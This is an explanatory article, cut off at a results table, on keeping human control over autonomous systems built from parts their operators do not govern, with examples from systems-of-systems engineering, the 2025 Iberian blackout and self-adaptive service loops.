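# Human control of autonomous systems whose parts are not fully governed by their developers and managers

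## What it means not to govern every part of a system

Few large technical systems belong entirely to one organisation. Their developers and managers get data, computing, electricity or expert analysis from outside suppliers, who have other customers and their own plans. An *ungoverned part* is a component that a system's developers and managers cannot fully inspect, change, schedule, direct or exclude. When a system depends on such parts and also acts for long periods without a person making decisions, it becomes hard to say who controls it and how.

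A home-care company, for instance, monitors patients in their homes and sends the readings to outside medical services for analysis. A grid operator, which keeps a region's electricity supply equal to demand, relies on generators that private firms and households own. A travel firm takes bookings through an *AI agent*, software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. The firm rents the model over the internet from the company that trained it. The course slides *Systems of Systems* (2014) include another everyday example, an online bank that checks loan applicants against a credit agency's records. Each of these organisations is responsible to its customers for the whole service but depends on a part that someone else owns.

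### Five kinds of missing control

The most obvious power that developers and managers can lack over a part is the power to inspect it. The travel firm sees every answer the model gives, but not the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers) or the data behind them. Military engineers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Understanding the Current State of US Defense Systems of Systems* (Dahmann and Baldwin, 2008), which drew on the experience of 18 American defence programmes and offices, reported that the people in charge of a combined system may not fully understand how its member systems work, alone or together, and may not even know of every system that affects the result.

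Being able to change a part is separate from understanding it. A grid operator's engineers may understand a gas turbine in detail and still have no right to alter it. The home-care company can report a fault in a medical service's analysis, but the service's own staff decide whether to fix it. Conversely, a firm that downloads a model with published weights, instead of renting one, can retrain it at will but may still be unable to explain a particular answer.

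The travel firm does not control when the model changes. It may find that the provider has replaced the model with a newer version, and the firm's tests on the old version are then weak evidence about the new one. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the systems engineering profession's online reference work, lists this kind of independent change among the field's main difficulties. The combined parts can behave unpredictably even where engineers understand each part well.

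An operator may also be unable to set a part's purpose. A private power plant exists to earn money for its owner, who runs it when the price of electricity covers the cost of fuel. This usually suits the grid, but it may not. Similarly, according to the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008), organisations that design a service for many users normally keep authority over its development and are unlikely to commit themselves to one customer.

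Last, the operator may have no say over whether the part joins or leaves the system. The plant's owner can close it, and the model's provider can withdraw the model. A grid operator may also have to accept any generator that meets the connection rules, including thousands of rooftop solar panels that it would rather not plan around.

### Systems of systems

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) gives the standard account of these arrangements. It proposes two tests for telling a system of systems from a system that is merely complicated. The components have *operational independence* if each could still do useful work for its own customers after the whole was taken apart. They have *managerial independence* if they actually do operate independently, with separate organisations acquiring them and keeping them in operation for their own purposes. An air defence network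 passes both tests if its radars, missile batteries and command posts can and do operate independently. A single missile fails, however intricate it is, because its motor and sensor have no use apart from it.

The tests do not depend on size or distance. On Maier's view, a network of independent components could pass them even if it sat entirely on one ship. SEBoK credits Maier with five characteristics, adding geographical spread, gradual evolution and emergent behaviour (effects that appear only when the parts interact), but it too treats the two kinds of independence as decisive.

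The medical services, the generators and the rented model all pass Maier's tests, or come close. But a part can be ungoverned without passing them. A sealed control unit fails the test of operational independence because it does nothing useful by itself, yet its buyer cannot read or change its software. The International Space Station, as Maier described it during construction, was an awkward in-between case. Its designers had coupled the parts as tightly as if one organisation commanded them all, although none did. The assembly needed one Russian component to stay in orbit, but NASA, which was integrating the station, had limited influence over whether the Russian agency would deliver it on time, or at all.

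Maier argues that a system built for one purpose should cost less than one made of independent parts, which duplicate one another's equipment. People accept the extra cost because the parts are worth having separately, or because no single customer pays the whole bill and so nobody can minimise it. The manager of the whole system also cannot easily solve the problem by spending money or giving orders. According to the Department of Defense guide, many military systems serve several larger systems at once, so putting one under the control of a single larger system would take it away from the others. The guide concludes that the problem will probably persist.

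The amount of authority held at the centre varies. Maier distinguished three types of system: directed, collaborative and virtual. Dahmann and Baldwin added "acknowledged" ten years later, because the defence programmes they studied fell between directed and collaborative. These programmes had objectives, managers and funding for the whole, but the member systems also kept their own. The four types are now part of an international standard.

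| Type | Authority over the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes. The parts can work alone but normally serve those purposes. | Most integrated air defence networks (Maier) |
| Acknowledged | The whole has a manager, objectives and funds. Each part keeps its own owner, objectives and funds, and changes by agreement. | Most of the military cases behind the Department of Defense guide |
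| Collaborative | Nobody at the centre can compel. The owners cooperate more or less voluntarily on agreed purposes. | The Internet (Maier) |
| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose. | The World Wide Web and national economies (Maier) |

The home-care service is acknowledged because the company has a purpose, a budget and a manager for the service as a whole, and the medical providers have their own. A power grid is harder to classify. It is also acknowledged when it has large private plants under contract, but it becomes directed during an emergency if the law lets the grid operator order plants on or off. The rooftop panels at its edge, whose owners have agreed on nothing, look more like a virtual system. SEBoK notes that most real cases combine types and that the mixture may change over time.

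The travel firm's agent fits the scheme least well. It is formally an acknowledged system, a type that assumes the parts change by agreement with the whole. But a small customer of a large model provider has little agreement with the provider beyond the standard terms, so the firm's position is weaker than the label suggests. When the agent deals with other firms' agents on the open web, with no common manager or purpose, that wider system is of the virtual type.

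Maier warns that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will have less control over its purpose and operation than they believe, and will count on unreliable cooperation across organisational boundaries. The manager of a directed system can, up to a point, require a part to act against its own advantage, but this is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. People who mistake a virtual system for a collaborative one will be surprised by new uses, which can appear at any time. Maier's example is the Web, which researchers meant for exchanging scientific data.

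Some engineers doubt that even the strongest type, the directed system, exists as described. Sommerville argues in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* that "directed" implies an authority no real organisation has, because management is always a matter of negotiation. He would classify these systems by governance, meaning who sets the goals, policies and constraints, and use "management" only for carrying out the policies. His three types are organisational systems (one company governs and manages everything), federated systems (a voluntary body of owners makes binding decisions) and coalitions (the owners only cooperate informally, for instance by not changing a data feed's format without notice). Sommerville's claim about authority is too sweeping, since military commands do issue orders. But Dahmann and Baldwin also found that directed systems are rare and often not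 purely directed, so operators who think they have one should probably check.

Because builders have limited authority over the parts, Maier advises them to choose carefully what to control. If they try to control too much, they will fail because they lack the power, and if they control too little, the parts will not form a system. Maier recommends focusing on the interfaces, the agreed forms in which parts exchange information. Builders should also give each owner a reason to keep their part in the system, and make sure the system can survive the loss of any part, since no one can guarantee that a part will remain available.

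An operator can build a great deal on parts that it does not govern, but it cannot guarantee more than those parts allow. In the 1990s, developers added telephone calls to the Internet without any help from the people who designed its basic protocols or the companies that carried its traffic. However, they could not promise their users a given quality of call, because the underlying protocols did not bound delays and errors at the same time.

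### Who does what, and what a system does alone

Several parties share the work, and one organisation may fill more than one role. *Developers* design and build the system or a part of it. *Managers* set its goals, hold its budget and approve changes. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the whole system and is accountable for it from day to day. (Writers on aviation and weapons often use "operator" to mean the person at the controls.) The *owner* has authority over a particular part, and is not always the operator. The travel firm is the operator of its agent, and also the developer if its own staff wrote the software. The model provider is the developer and owner of the model.

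*Runtime adaptation* is a change that a system makes to its own behaviour or structure while in use. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes how such systems are usually divided into two parts. The *managed system* does the work people built it to do. The *managing system* is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its surroundings and adjusts the managed system. In a network of battery-powered sensors, for example, the managed system collects data and the managing system keeps energy use as low as possible. People set the goals of the adaptation, and the loop works towards them with little or no human help.

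A person *in the loop* must act before the system proceeds, while a person *on the loop* watches and may step in. Mahdavi Hezavehi defines *in the loop* slightly differently, to include anyone who carries out part of the managing system's work, whether or not the rest of the system waits for them.

People use "automatic", "adaptive" and "autonomous" loosely, but the differences matter for control. *Automatic* behaviour is a fixed response to a given condition, as when a circuit breaker opens because the current is too high. Behaviour is *adaptive* when the response itself changes. For example, the home-care service stops calling a medical provider that has become unreliable and calls another. A system's behaviour is *autonomous* when it selects actions over some period without a person deciding on each one. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets after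 launch with no further human intervention. A system can be autonomous without being adaptive. The travel agent chooses its own steps through a booking, but it has not adapted if its software and settings stay the same from one month to the next.

### What human control consists of

*Human control* is people's ability to set a system's purposes, limit its actions, notice what it does, and stop or reverse it in time. *Oversight* is the part of control that involves watching and judging the system, and it amounts to control only when the people who watch also have the power to intervene. Because all four abilities concern the whole system, they do not require people to govern every part, but each gap in how the parts are governed weakens at least one of these abilities.

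The travel firm can still set the system's purpose, which is to book trips that customers want. It can also limit the agent's actions where they reach the outside world, for example by capping its spending. Noticing problems is harder, because the firm cannot look inside the model and may not hear of a new version until bookings start to go wrong. The firm can stop the agent by cutting the connection, but reversal may be impossible, because a customer's ticket may be non-refundable and the provider may no longer offer the earlier version of the model. A grid operator, by contrast, can see a plant's output well enough, but disconnecting a large plant to end a fault may itself cause a shortage. The power to stop a part is therefore useful only to the extent that the system can carry on without it.

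Philosophers have approached control through the question of responsibility. The phrase *meaningful human control* arose in the debate on autonomous weapons, where it named what people must keep when machines apply force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may lack both the information and the options needed to affect what matters. Even a person who does have influence may misjudge what the system can do.

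They replace presence with two necessary conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The response must be robust, meaning that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. When someone examined how it did this, it turned out to be detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A classifier that tracked wolves would identify a wolf in any landscape and would not mistake a husky in the snow for one.

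The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must meet both demands. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that only commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. That system is outside meaningful human control, even though no one is lying or obviously careless.

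This account and the four abilities partly overlap. Tracking mainly concerns purposes and limits, and tracing concerns the understanding without which noticing is useless. But neither condition requires that anyone be able to stop the system once it is running. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that control does not need a person close to the action in time or space, and they leave open that future weapons could meet both conditions with nobody deciding on each attack. The account differs from the four abilities because of its aim, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as specifying the control needed to avoid responsibility gaps, cases where no moral agent is responsible for an outcome. The four abilities are practical powers, and a firm could hold all of them on paper while the employee with the stop button had no idea when to press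 it. The philosophical account is more useful to someone worried about blame than to someone worried about damage in progress, who will want the power to stop the system.

Ungoverned parts make both conditions harder to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track relevant human reasons but do not say whose. The reasons of designers or lawmakers may count as well as those of the operator. A power plant that shuts down because the price has fallen responds to a human reason, its owner's wish for income. Whether the grid is then under meaningful human control depends on whether the relevant reason is that wish or the public's need for power, and the definition cannot settle that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and expect people who agree on the condition to disagree about whether a given system meets it.

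Tracing is harder when knowledge is divided between companies. The model provider's engineers may know where the model fails, while the travel firm's manager deals with the customers, so the gap between programmers and commanders reappears between two companies linked by a contract. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case in aviation. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let the pilot meet their obligations. The pilot needs engineers, inspectors and mechanics to help with this check, so the designers have a duty not to make it unreasonably difficult. A manager can enforce that within one airline, but the travel firm can only ask the provider for the information or look for another provider.

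## Why such systems must sometimes act before a person can

Asking a supplier for information takes time, and so does finding another supplier. When an ungoverned part fails, the operator may not have that time. The case for letting a system respond by itself rests on four premises:

1. An ungoverned part can fail or change without warning.
2. The operator cannot prevent this and can only compensate for it, for example by switching to another part.
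3. Compensation is useful only if it takes effect before the harm occurs.
4. People are sometimes too slow to compensate in time.

If all four are true of some event, an operator who wants to avoid the harm needs an automatic response to that event. A fixed rule, such as a circuit breaker, may be enough, without a system that learns or makes plans. The automatic response may still fail. The argument also has to be made separately for each kind of event, because people who are too slow to handle one emergency may be fast enough to handle another.

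The premise about prevention is the easiest to dispute. Operators can often make a failure less likely by choosing suppliers carefully or paying them for reliability. But unless they can rule out failure, they still need to know what will happen if the part fails.

### The time condition

Whether people are too slow is a matter of arithmetic. A person can deal with an event only if

**time to detect + time to notify + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm**

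All of these times are measured from the moment the part fails or changes. Detection ends when an instrument or program registers the change, and notification ends when the news reaches a person with the power to respond. The time to act includes the delay before the action has its effect. The condition also assumes that this person is free, since someone handling several alarms will take longer on each.

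Parts that the operator does not fully govern slow several stages of a human response, because the operator may notice a failure late and then need help from the part's owner. An automatic response removes the wait for a person, but it still has to detect the problem and act in time.

A short circuit on a power line can damage equipment within a fraction of a second. An engineer cannot read an alarm that quickly, so the response has to be automatic.

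A failed web service usually leaves a little more time. Suppose a patient's reading suggests a heart problem, and the outside service that the home-care company uses to analyse it has stopped responding. If the company needs a result within ten seconds, the response must again be automatic, because a program can wait two seconds for a reply and then call another provider, while an engineer on call would need minutes. If the reading is only a routine weekly weight, it can wait in a queue until morning, which leaves people plenty of time to deal with the failure.

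Suppose the travel firm's model provider gives thirty days' notice of new contract terms. The firm might take a week to notice the message, a week to get legal advice and a week to move to another provider. That is 21 days, so people can act in time, and the need for speed gives no reason to let software accept or reject the terms. If the firm misses the deadline, the most likely reason is that nobody read the notice, which the firm can prevent by making someone responsible for reading it.

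### Computers that manage themselves

IBM made the best-known early case for self-managing computers. In 2001 it warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. Two of its researchers, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, set out a research programme in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). IBM took the word "autonomic" from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious thought. Administrators would set high-level goals, and the computers would install and configure their own components, tune their own performance, repair faults and defend themselves against attack.

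Kephart and Chess argued for automation partly because skilled administrators were expensive and scarce. They also argued that designers could no longer foresee how all the parts of a large system would interact, and that people would not be able to respond in time to rapidly changing demands. Only the point about speed supports the claim that some responses *must* be automatic. The cost of administrators shows only that automation is attractive.

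Companies still use such systems for both reasons. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues invited 355 practitioners to answer a questionnaire between late 2020 and mid-2022 and received 184 valid responses from 21 countries. They describe two complementary uses of feedback loops: to automate work that human operators would otherwise do, and to handle conditions that are hard to predict before a system is in use. Their typical examples are cloud services that add or remove computing capacity as demand changes, and automated server management.

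Some of the problems listed in the survey start outside the operator's control, including unpredictable errors in external services, uncertain workloads and malicious attacks. An external service that fails is an ungoverned part in the strict sense. Customer demand creates the same need to compensate, though it is not part of the system, because the operator cannot keep it steady. Much of this automation is probably a convenience, since an engineer could add servers by hand if demand rose slowly over a month. Automation is less optional when demand surges suddenly. The survey is better evidence of how companies use self-adaptation than of how common it is, because the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks.

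### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, published the final report of a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel found that the collapse had many interacting causes and that no single one explained it.

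The collapse began with the voltage, which is roughly like pressure in a pipe. To keep voltage steady, a grid has to balance *reactive power*, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. If the voltage gets too high, automatic switches called protection relays disconnect power plants to prevent damage to their equipment.

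Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, depended on other companies' plants for much of this balancing. Spanish rules required wind and solar farms to run at a *fixed power factor*, so each farm absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity it was producing, whatever the voltage was. Conventional plants were supposed to give more active support, but Power Magazine reports that several large ones met their required level less than 75% of the time, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local distribution companies could see or control most of the small rooftop solar installations.

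The relays were also outside Red Eléctrica's direct control. The panel found that many plants' settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

In the half hour before the blackout, two episodes of oscillation disturbed the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed them by cutting exports from Spain and reconnecting power lines. This left lines more lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. ENTSO-E's slide deck *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) reports that about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The remaining reactors would connect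 only if someone switched them on.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). |
| 12:32:57 | A relay disconnects a transformer near Granada, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
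| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. Automatic schemes cut off some customers to reduce demand. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stops. |

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), whose current version draws on the panel's final report, explains why the disconnections spread. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that absorbs reactive power takes in about 0.203 units of it for every unit of electricity it delivers. When the renewable plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid therefore lost about 100 megavars (units of reactive power) of absorption (0.203 × 500). It lost another 165 megavars when the Granada transformer disconnected. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too.

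Every relay that worked correctly protected its owner's equipment and, from the owner's point of view, met the time condition, but the same action harmed the grid as a whole. The automatic response was in the wrong place and acted on the wrong information. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, gives the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts, which was below the upper limits in both Portugal (420 kilovolts) and Spain (435 kilovolts). Albustami and Taha point out that relays generally measure the voltage inside a plant or its local network, which is usually not the voltage that the grid's control room monitors.

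The automatic cutting of demand did not help either. It worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, warns that when a grid's voltage is too high and there are too few ways to control it, cutting off customers can raise the voltage further and speed up the collapse.

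Only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism with the European grid. Albustami and Taha report that the panel found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds. In that time, only automatic controls on generators, direct-current links and STATCOMs (electronic devices that adjust reactive power within hundreds of milliseconds) could have limited the voltage rise. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and it recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors.

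Other countries had already automated some of this switching. According to EPRI, the French grid operator switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Spain had automated the disconnection of plants, but it still relied on people to switch the reactors that would have lowered the voltage.

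Whether a person had time to act depends heavily on when the clock starts. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) describes abnormal voltage swings on 31 January, 22 April and 24 April, and instability from about 9:00 on the day of the blackout. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. It also notes that high voltage disconnected some large customers at around 10:30, and that operators did not then run the grid more cautiously, for instance by starting hydroelectric plants that could help control the voltage.

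In recordings of calls between control rooms, operators acknowledged a shortage of suitable plants in the south. They said the order in which the market selects plants made it hard to get more, but did not discuss whether they had the authority to depart from that order. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and Endesa supplied the recordings, so the criticism of the grid operator should be treated with some caution. Still, people seem to have had hours to make the grid safer before the cascade began, but only seconds to save it afterwards.

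Better tools might help them use those hours. Albustami and Taha propose a program that calculates in advance which relays a given event would trigger and flags plants whose data are too poor to tell. In their simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 nodes, it identified every event that set off a second disconnection within the time relays take to act. No one has shown in a control room that it would work as well with the incomplete data of a real grid.

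WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigating panel as saying it could not establish why some units had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault records.

### Alternatives to automatic action

An operator may prefer to remove the need for an automatic response, and there are several ways to try.

One option is to loosen the coupling between the parts, so that a failure takes longer to do harm or does not spread. The home-care company does this by queuing routine readings. On a grid, a wider safety margin has a similar effect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but some plants were required to stay connected only up to that level, which left no margin. The panel recommended that Spain keep to the usual European ceiling of 420 kilovolts.

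Cutting a connection can also contain a failure. The rest of Europe suffered no disturbance after its lines to Spain disconnected, but that separation was automatic, and it cut Spain and Portugal off from outside support. Looser coupling is the better choice when work can wait or each part can run alone for a while, but a poor one when the parts are valuable mainly because they are connected, as with neighbouring grids that share reserves.

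Another option is to buy control by contract. Spain already paid conventional plants to control voltage, which cost consumers about €1.2 billion in 2025, according to infoLibre's *Las plantas fotovoltaicas comienzan ya a regular la tensión de la red*. The payments did not guarantee the service. infoLibre's *Las plantas fotovoltaicas se adaptan para controlar la tensión de la red* reports that the Spanish government said the ten plants assigned to control voltage on the day of the blackout had failed to do so, and that the European investigation later confirmed this.

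Spain has since opened the service to renewable plants. About 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts had qualified by late October 2026 (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). The regulator set the price at €1 per megavar-hour. The solar industry's association says this does not cover its members' costs, and puts the figure for gas plants at €106 to €110.

These contracts pay for a plant's own controls to respond automatically in a way that suits the grid, but they do not give people more time. A fast event still needs an automatic response, and the contracts determine what that response will be. Contractual control can replace automation when events take hours or days, as with a supplier's new terms or the work of restarting a grid. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local plants failed after the blackout. González (2026) reports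 in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the regulator wants Red Eléctrica to have more control over the plants that restore supply, and that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process.

An operator can also slow the system down. Some of the speed in Spain came from human arrangements. Renewable plants could change their output very quickly, for instance when market schedules changed. Without limits on the rate, these changes sometimes disturbed the voltage as much as switching a piece of grid equipment. *Installed BESS capacity in Spain grew by 589% since 2025 blackout* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that revised operating procedures now allow these plants to raise and lower their output in a controlled way.

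Such limits work on deliberate changes, but they cannot slow the rise in voltage after a transformer disconnects, because physics determines its speed. A longer delay on a relay also exposes the owner's equipment to high voltage for longer. Slowing down is better when the speed is optional and waiting does little harm. For example, the travel firm could hold every unusually expensive booking for an hour so that an employee can review it, provided the fare will still be available.

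The most radical alternative is not to build the system, or not to let it depend on the ungoverned part. It is too late to do this for an existing national grid, but a regulator can still apply the principle to additions, for example by rejecting new solar panels that disconnect when voltage briefly rises. EPRI also suggests that operators may need to run grids with larger margins until their tools and training suit the way grids now behave.

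An operator considering a new system can still decide not to run it. Suppose the home-care company were considering a pump that would adjust a patient's medication based on an outside provider's analysis. The provider might change its software without notice, and a wrong dose could do permanent harm before a nurse saw the alarm. Unless the company had an automatic safeguard it had good reason to trust, it should do without the pump and leave the adjustment to a nurse. The four premises show that an automatic response is necessary only if the operator has already decided to run the system.

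## How a system adapts without a person

An operator of such a system needs a mechanism that responds while people are asleep or busy. In self-adaptive software, this is usually a feedback loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Engineers call the loop *MAPE-K*, after the four steps and the knowledge they share. Kephart and Chess described the loop in 2003, and *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (2026) still presents it as the way to separate the managing system from the managed system.

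### The Tele Assistance System

The home-care company's service works much like the Tele Assistance System, a simulation that Weyns and Calinescu presented in *Tele Assistance* (2015) so that researchers could compare adaptation methods on the same problem. A wearable device measures a patient's vital signs at intervals, and an outside medical service analyzes the readings. Depending on the analysis, the system may ask a pharmacy service to change the patient's drug or dose, or call an alarm service, which can send an ambulance. The patient can also call the alarm service directly with a panic button.

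Weyns and Calinescu gave each simulated service a failure rate and a price:

| Service | Failure rate | Cost per call (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm 1 | 11% | 4 |
| Alarm 2 | 4% | 12 |
| Alarm 3 | 18% | 2 |
| Medical analysis 1 | 12% | 4 |
| Medical analysis 2 | 7% | 14 |
| Medical analysis 3 | 18% | 2 |
| Pharmacy | 1% | 5 |

Fewer than 1% of requests to the system and fewer than 0.8% of alarm calls may fail, and the total cost should be as low as possible once those limits are met. Even the best alarm service fails 4% of the time, so the company can meet the alarm limit only by retrying failed calls or sending them to another service.

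Weyns and Calinescu describe five scenarios that call for adaptation. If a service fails or its response time varies, the system can switch to an equivalent service or call several at once. If a new service becomes available, the system can start using it. If people set a new goal, or the designers put the operations in the wrong order, the workflow itself may have to change. Linnaeus University's project web page, *Tele Assistance*, gives informing a patient's relatives of an alarm as an example of a new goal. Changes to the workflow last longer than a switch between services and need separate checks.

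### Monitor

The monitor collects measurements of the managed system and its surroundings. It keeps an up-to-date record of both and starts the analysis if something seems wrong. In the Tele Assistance System, small programs called probes record when each service call starts, whether it completes and what it costs. If the system sends a patient's reading to Medical analysis 3, the cheapest medical service, and the call fails, the monitor records the failure and passes it on for analysis.

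The monitor cannot find out why the call failed. Metzger, Chi and colleagues call this problem *limited visibility* in *Research Challenges on Online Service Quality Prediction for Proactive Adaptation*, which reports the conclusions of 40 experts at a workshop of the S-Cube research network. A customer can observe an outside service only through its interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the replies it returns. The customer does not know the service's architecture or code, which most providers are unwilling to share. The home-care company can therefore count failures and time the replies, but it cannot tell an overloaded server, which may recover in a minute, from a serious fault.

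A wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one. If a medical service promptly reports that a patient in danger is well, the monitor counts the call as a success because it completed. The simulation omits this problem because its services either work or fail. A real company could check for this by sending the service test readings whose correct analysis it already knows. Metzger and colleagues list a similar technique, testing services alongside their normal use, as one way to gather evidence of failures.

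The measurements may also be wrong. In *SimCA vs ActivFORMS*, Shevtsov, Iftikhar and Weyns ran two feedback loops on the Tele Assistance System, with different services and much lower failure rates. In one test they added a constant 3 milliseconds to the measured response time. Both loops still brought the measurement close to the target of 26 milliseconds, so the true response time was presumably about 23. That error was harmless, apart from any money spent on unnecessary speed. If the error had gone the other way, the loops would have left the service too slow while the measured time still met the target.

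### Analyse

The analysis checks the monitor's record against the goals that people have set. If the system is not meeting those goals, the analysis also assesses the alternatives. After the failed call, it compares two other medical services: Medical analysis 1, which fails 12% of the time and costs 4 units, and Medical analysis 2, which fails 7% of the time and costs 14 units.

It is hard to tell a lasting change in an ungoverned part from bad luck. If Alarm 2 normally fails 4% of the time, one failed call means little. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 16,000 attempts, so an outage is a better explanation. But waiting for the third failure may delay help for a patient.

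Metzger and colleagues point out that a false prediction of failure may lead the system to replace a working service with a faulty one, while a missed prediction leaves a failing service in place. They add that a method that predicts well at first may become less accurate as conditions change. An operator can compare predictions with what happened and stop relying on a method whose errors are growing.

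Some systems wait for more data before they act. The two loops that Shevtsov and colleagues compared adjusted the choice of services once every 100 requests, using averages over those requests. Averaging reduces the effect of random failures, but a service that breaks just after an adjustment may keep receiving requests until the next adjustment. Their design reduces the harm by letting the system resend a failed request to the same provider or another.

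### Plan

During planning, the system chooses among the assessed alternatives and works out the steps needed to carry out its choice. In practice, the boundary between analysis and planning is often unclear, and many systems combine the two.

Weyns and Calinescu tested two simple strategies. *Retry* calls the failed service up to two more times. *Select Reliable* switches to the equivalent service with the lowest failure rate and breaks ties by choosing the cheaper one. For the failed reading, Retry would call Medical analysis 3 again, and Select Reliable would call Medical analysis 2.

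SimCA, one of the loops in the comparison by Shevtsov and colleagues, plans for many requests at once. It calculates what share of them each provider should receive to meet the targets for failures and response time at the lowest cost. In each round it changes its internal setting for a target by

**(1 − p) / α × error**

where the error is the gap between the target and the measurement, α is the measured effect of the setting on the result, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that an engineer chooses. With p at 0.98, the loop corrects about 2% of the gap in each round. Shevtsov and colleagues estimate that it then needs around 40 rounds, or 4,000 requests, to move the response time from 26 to 28 milliseconds. When they lowered p to 0.7, the loop corrected about 30% of the gap each time and reacted much more strongly to random variation. The results swung so widely that the loop eventually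 had to measure the system's behaviour from the beginning again.

The experiment included two supplier problems. One medical service stopped working, and another's response time rose from 22 to 52 milliseconds. In both cases, SimCA at its more cautious setting found a new combination of services that met the targets, and so did the other loop, ActivFORMS. After the second problem, SimCA's combination was cheaper by about 1 cent per request.

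A system can plan only if it has alternatives to choose from. The Tele Assistance System has one pharmacy service, so if the pharmacy closes, neither strategy helps. The available services may also be unable to meet the goals. When Shevtsov and colleagues set an impossible target for response time, ActivFORMS moved to the nearest achievable value. SimCA is designed to notify the user in that case, but it also repeatedly restarts its measurements. For a medical service the notification is essential, because otherwise the system may miss its target for months without anyone finding out. The system should also continue with the best available combination until someone responds.

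Plans can also depend on a supplier's spare capacity. ActivFORMS sometimes moved a provider's share of requests from zero to 100% within 1,000 requests, which would require the provider to keep its full capacity free. If several customers' loops switch to the same backup at once, they may overload it, a problem no single loop can solve. Metzger and colleagues note that buying extra capacity can take much longer than assigning computers the operator already has, so the loop has to predict a failure further ahead.

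### Execute

The execute step turns the plan into commands to the managed system. In the Tele Assistance System, these commands can mark a service as unavailable, mark another as preferred or change the quality of service that the workflow requires. They all affect the company's side of the connection. The loop can stop sending readings to a medical service, but it cannot restart the service's computers or install an earlier version of its software.

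The result of a command may also be uncertain. If the pharmacy does not reply to an order, either the order or the reply may have been lost. If only the reply was lost, a retry could send the patient the drug twice. Analysing the same reading twice does no such harm. Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect, and Weyns and Calinescu allow simultaneous calls to several services only for idempotent operations.

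In the example code, calls fail only before the service has done anything, so a retry is always safe. A real company could give each order its own number so that the pharmacy can ignore duplicates. But this works only if the pharmacy's software checks the numbers, and the company cannot add that check itself.

### How well it worked

Weyns and Calinescu tested the strategies on requests that were 75% readings for analysis and 25% alarm calls. The system tried the cheapest services first.

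| Strategy | Failed requests | Failed alarm calls | Total cost (units) | Service calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18% | 22% | 8,120 | 1,561 |
| Retry | 0.5% | 1% | 9,950 | 1,981 |
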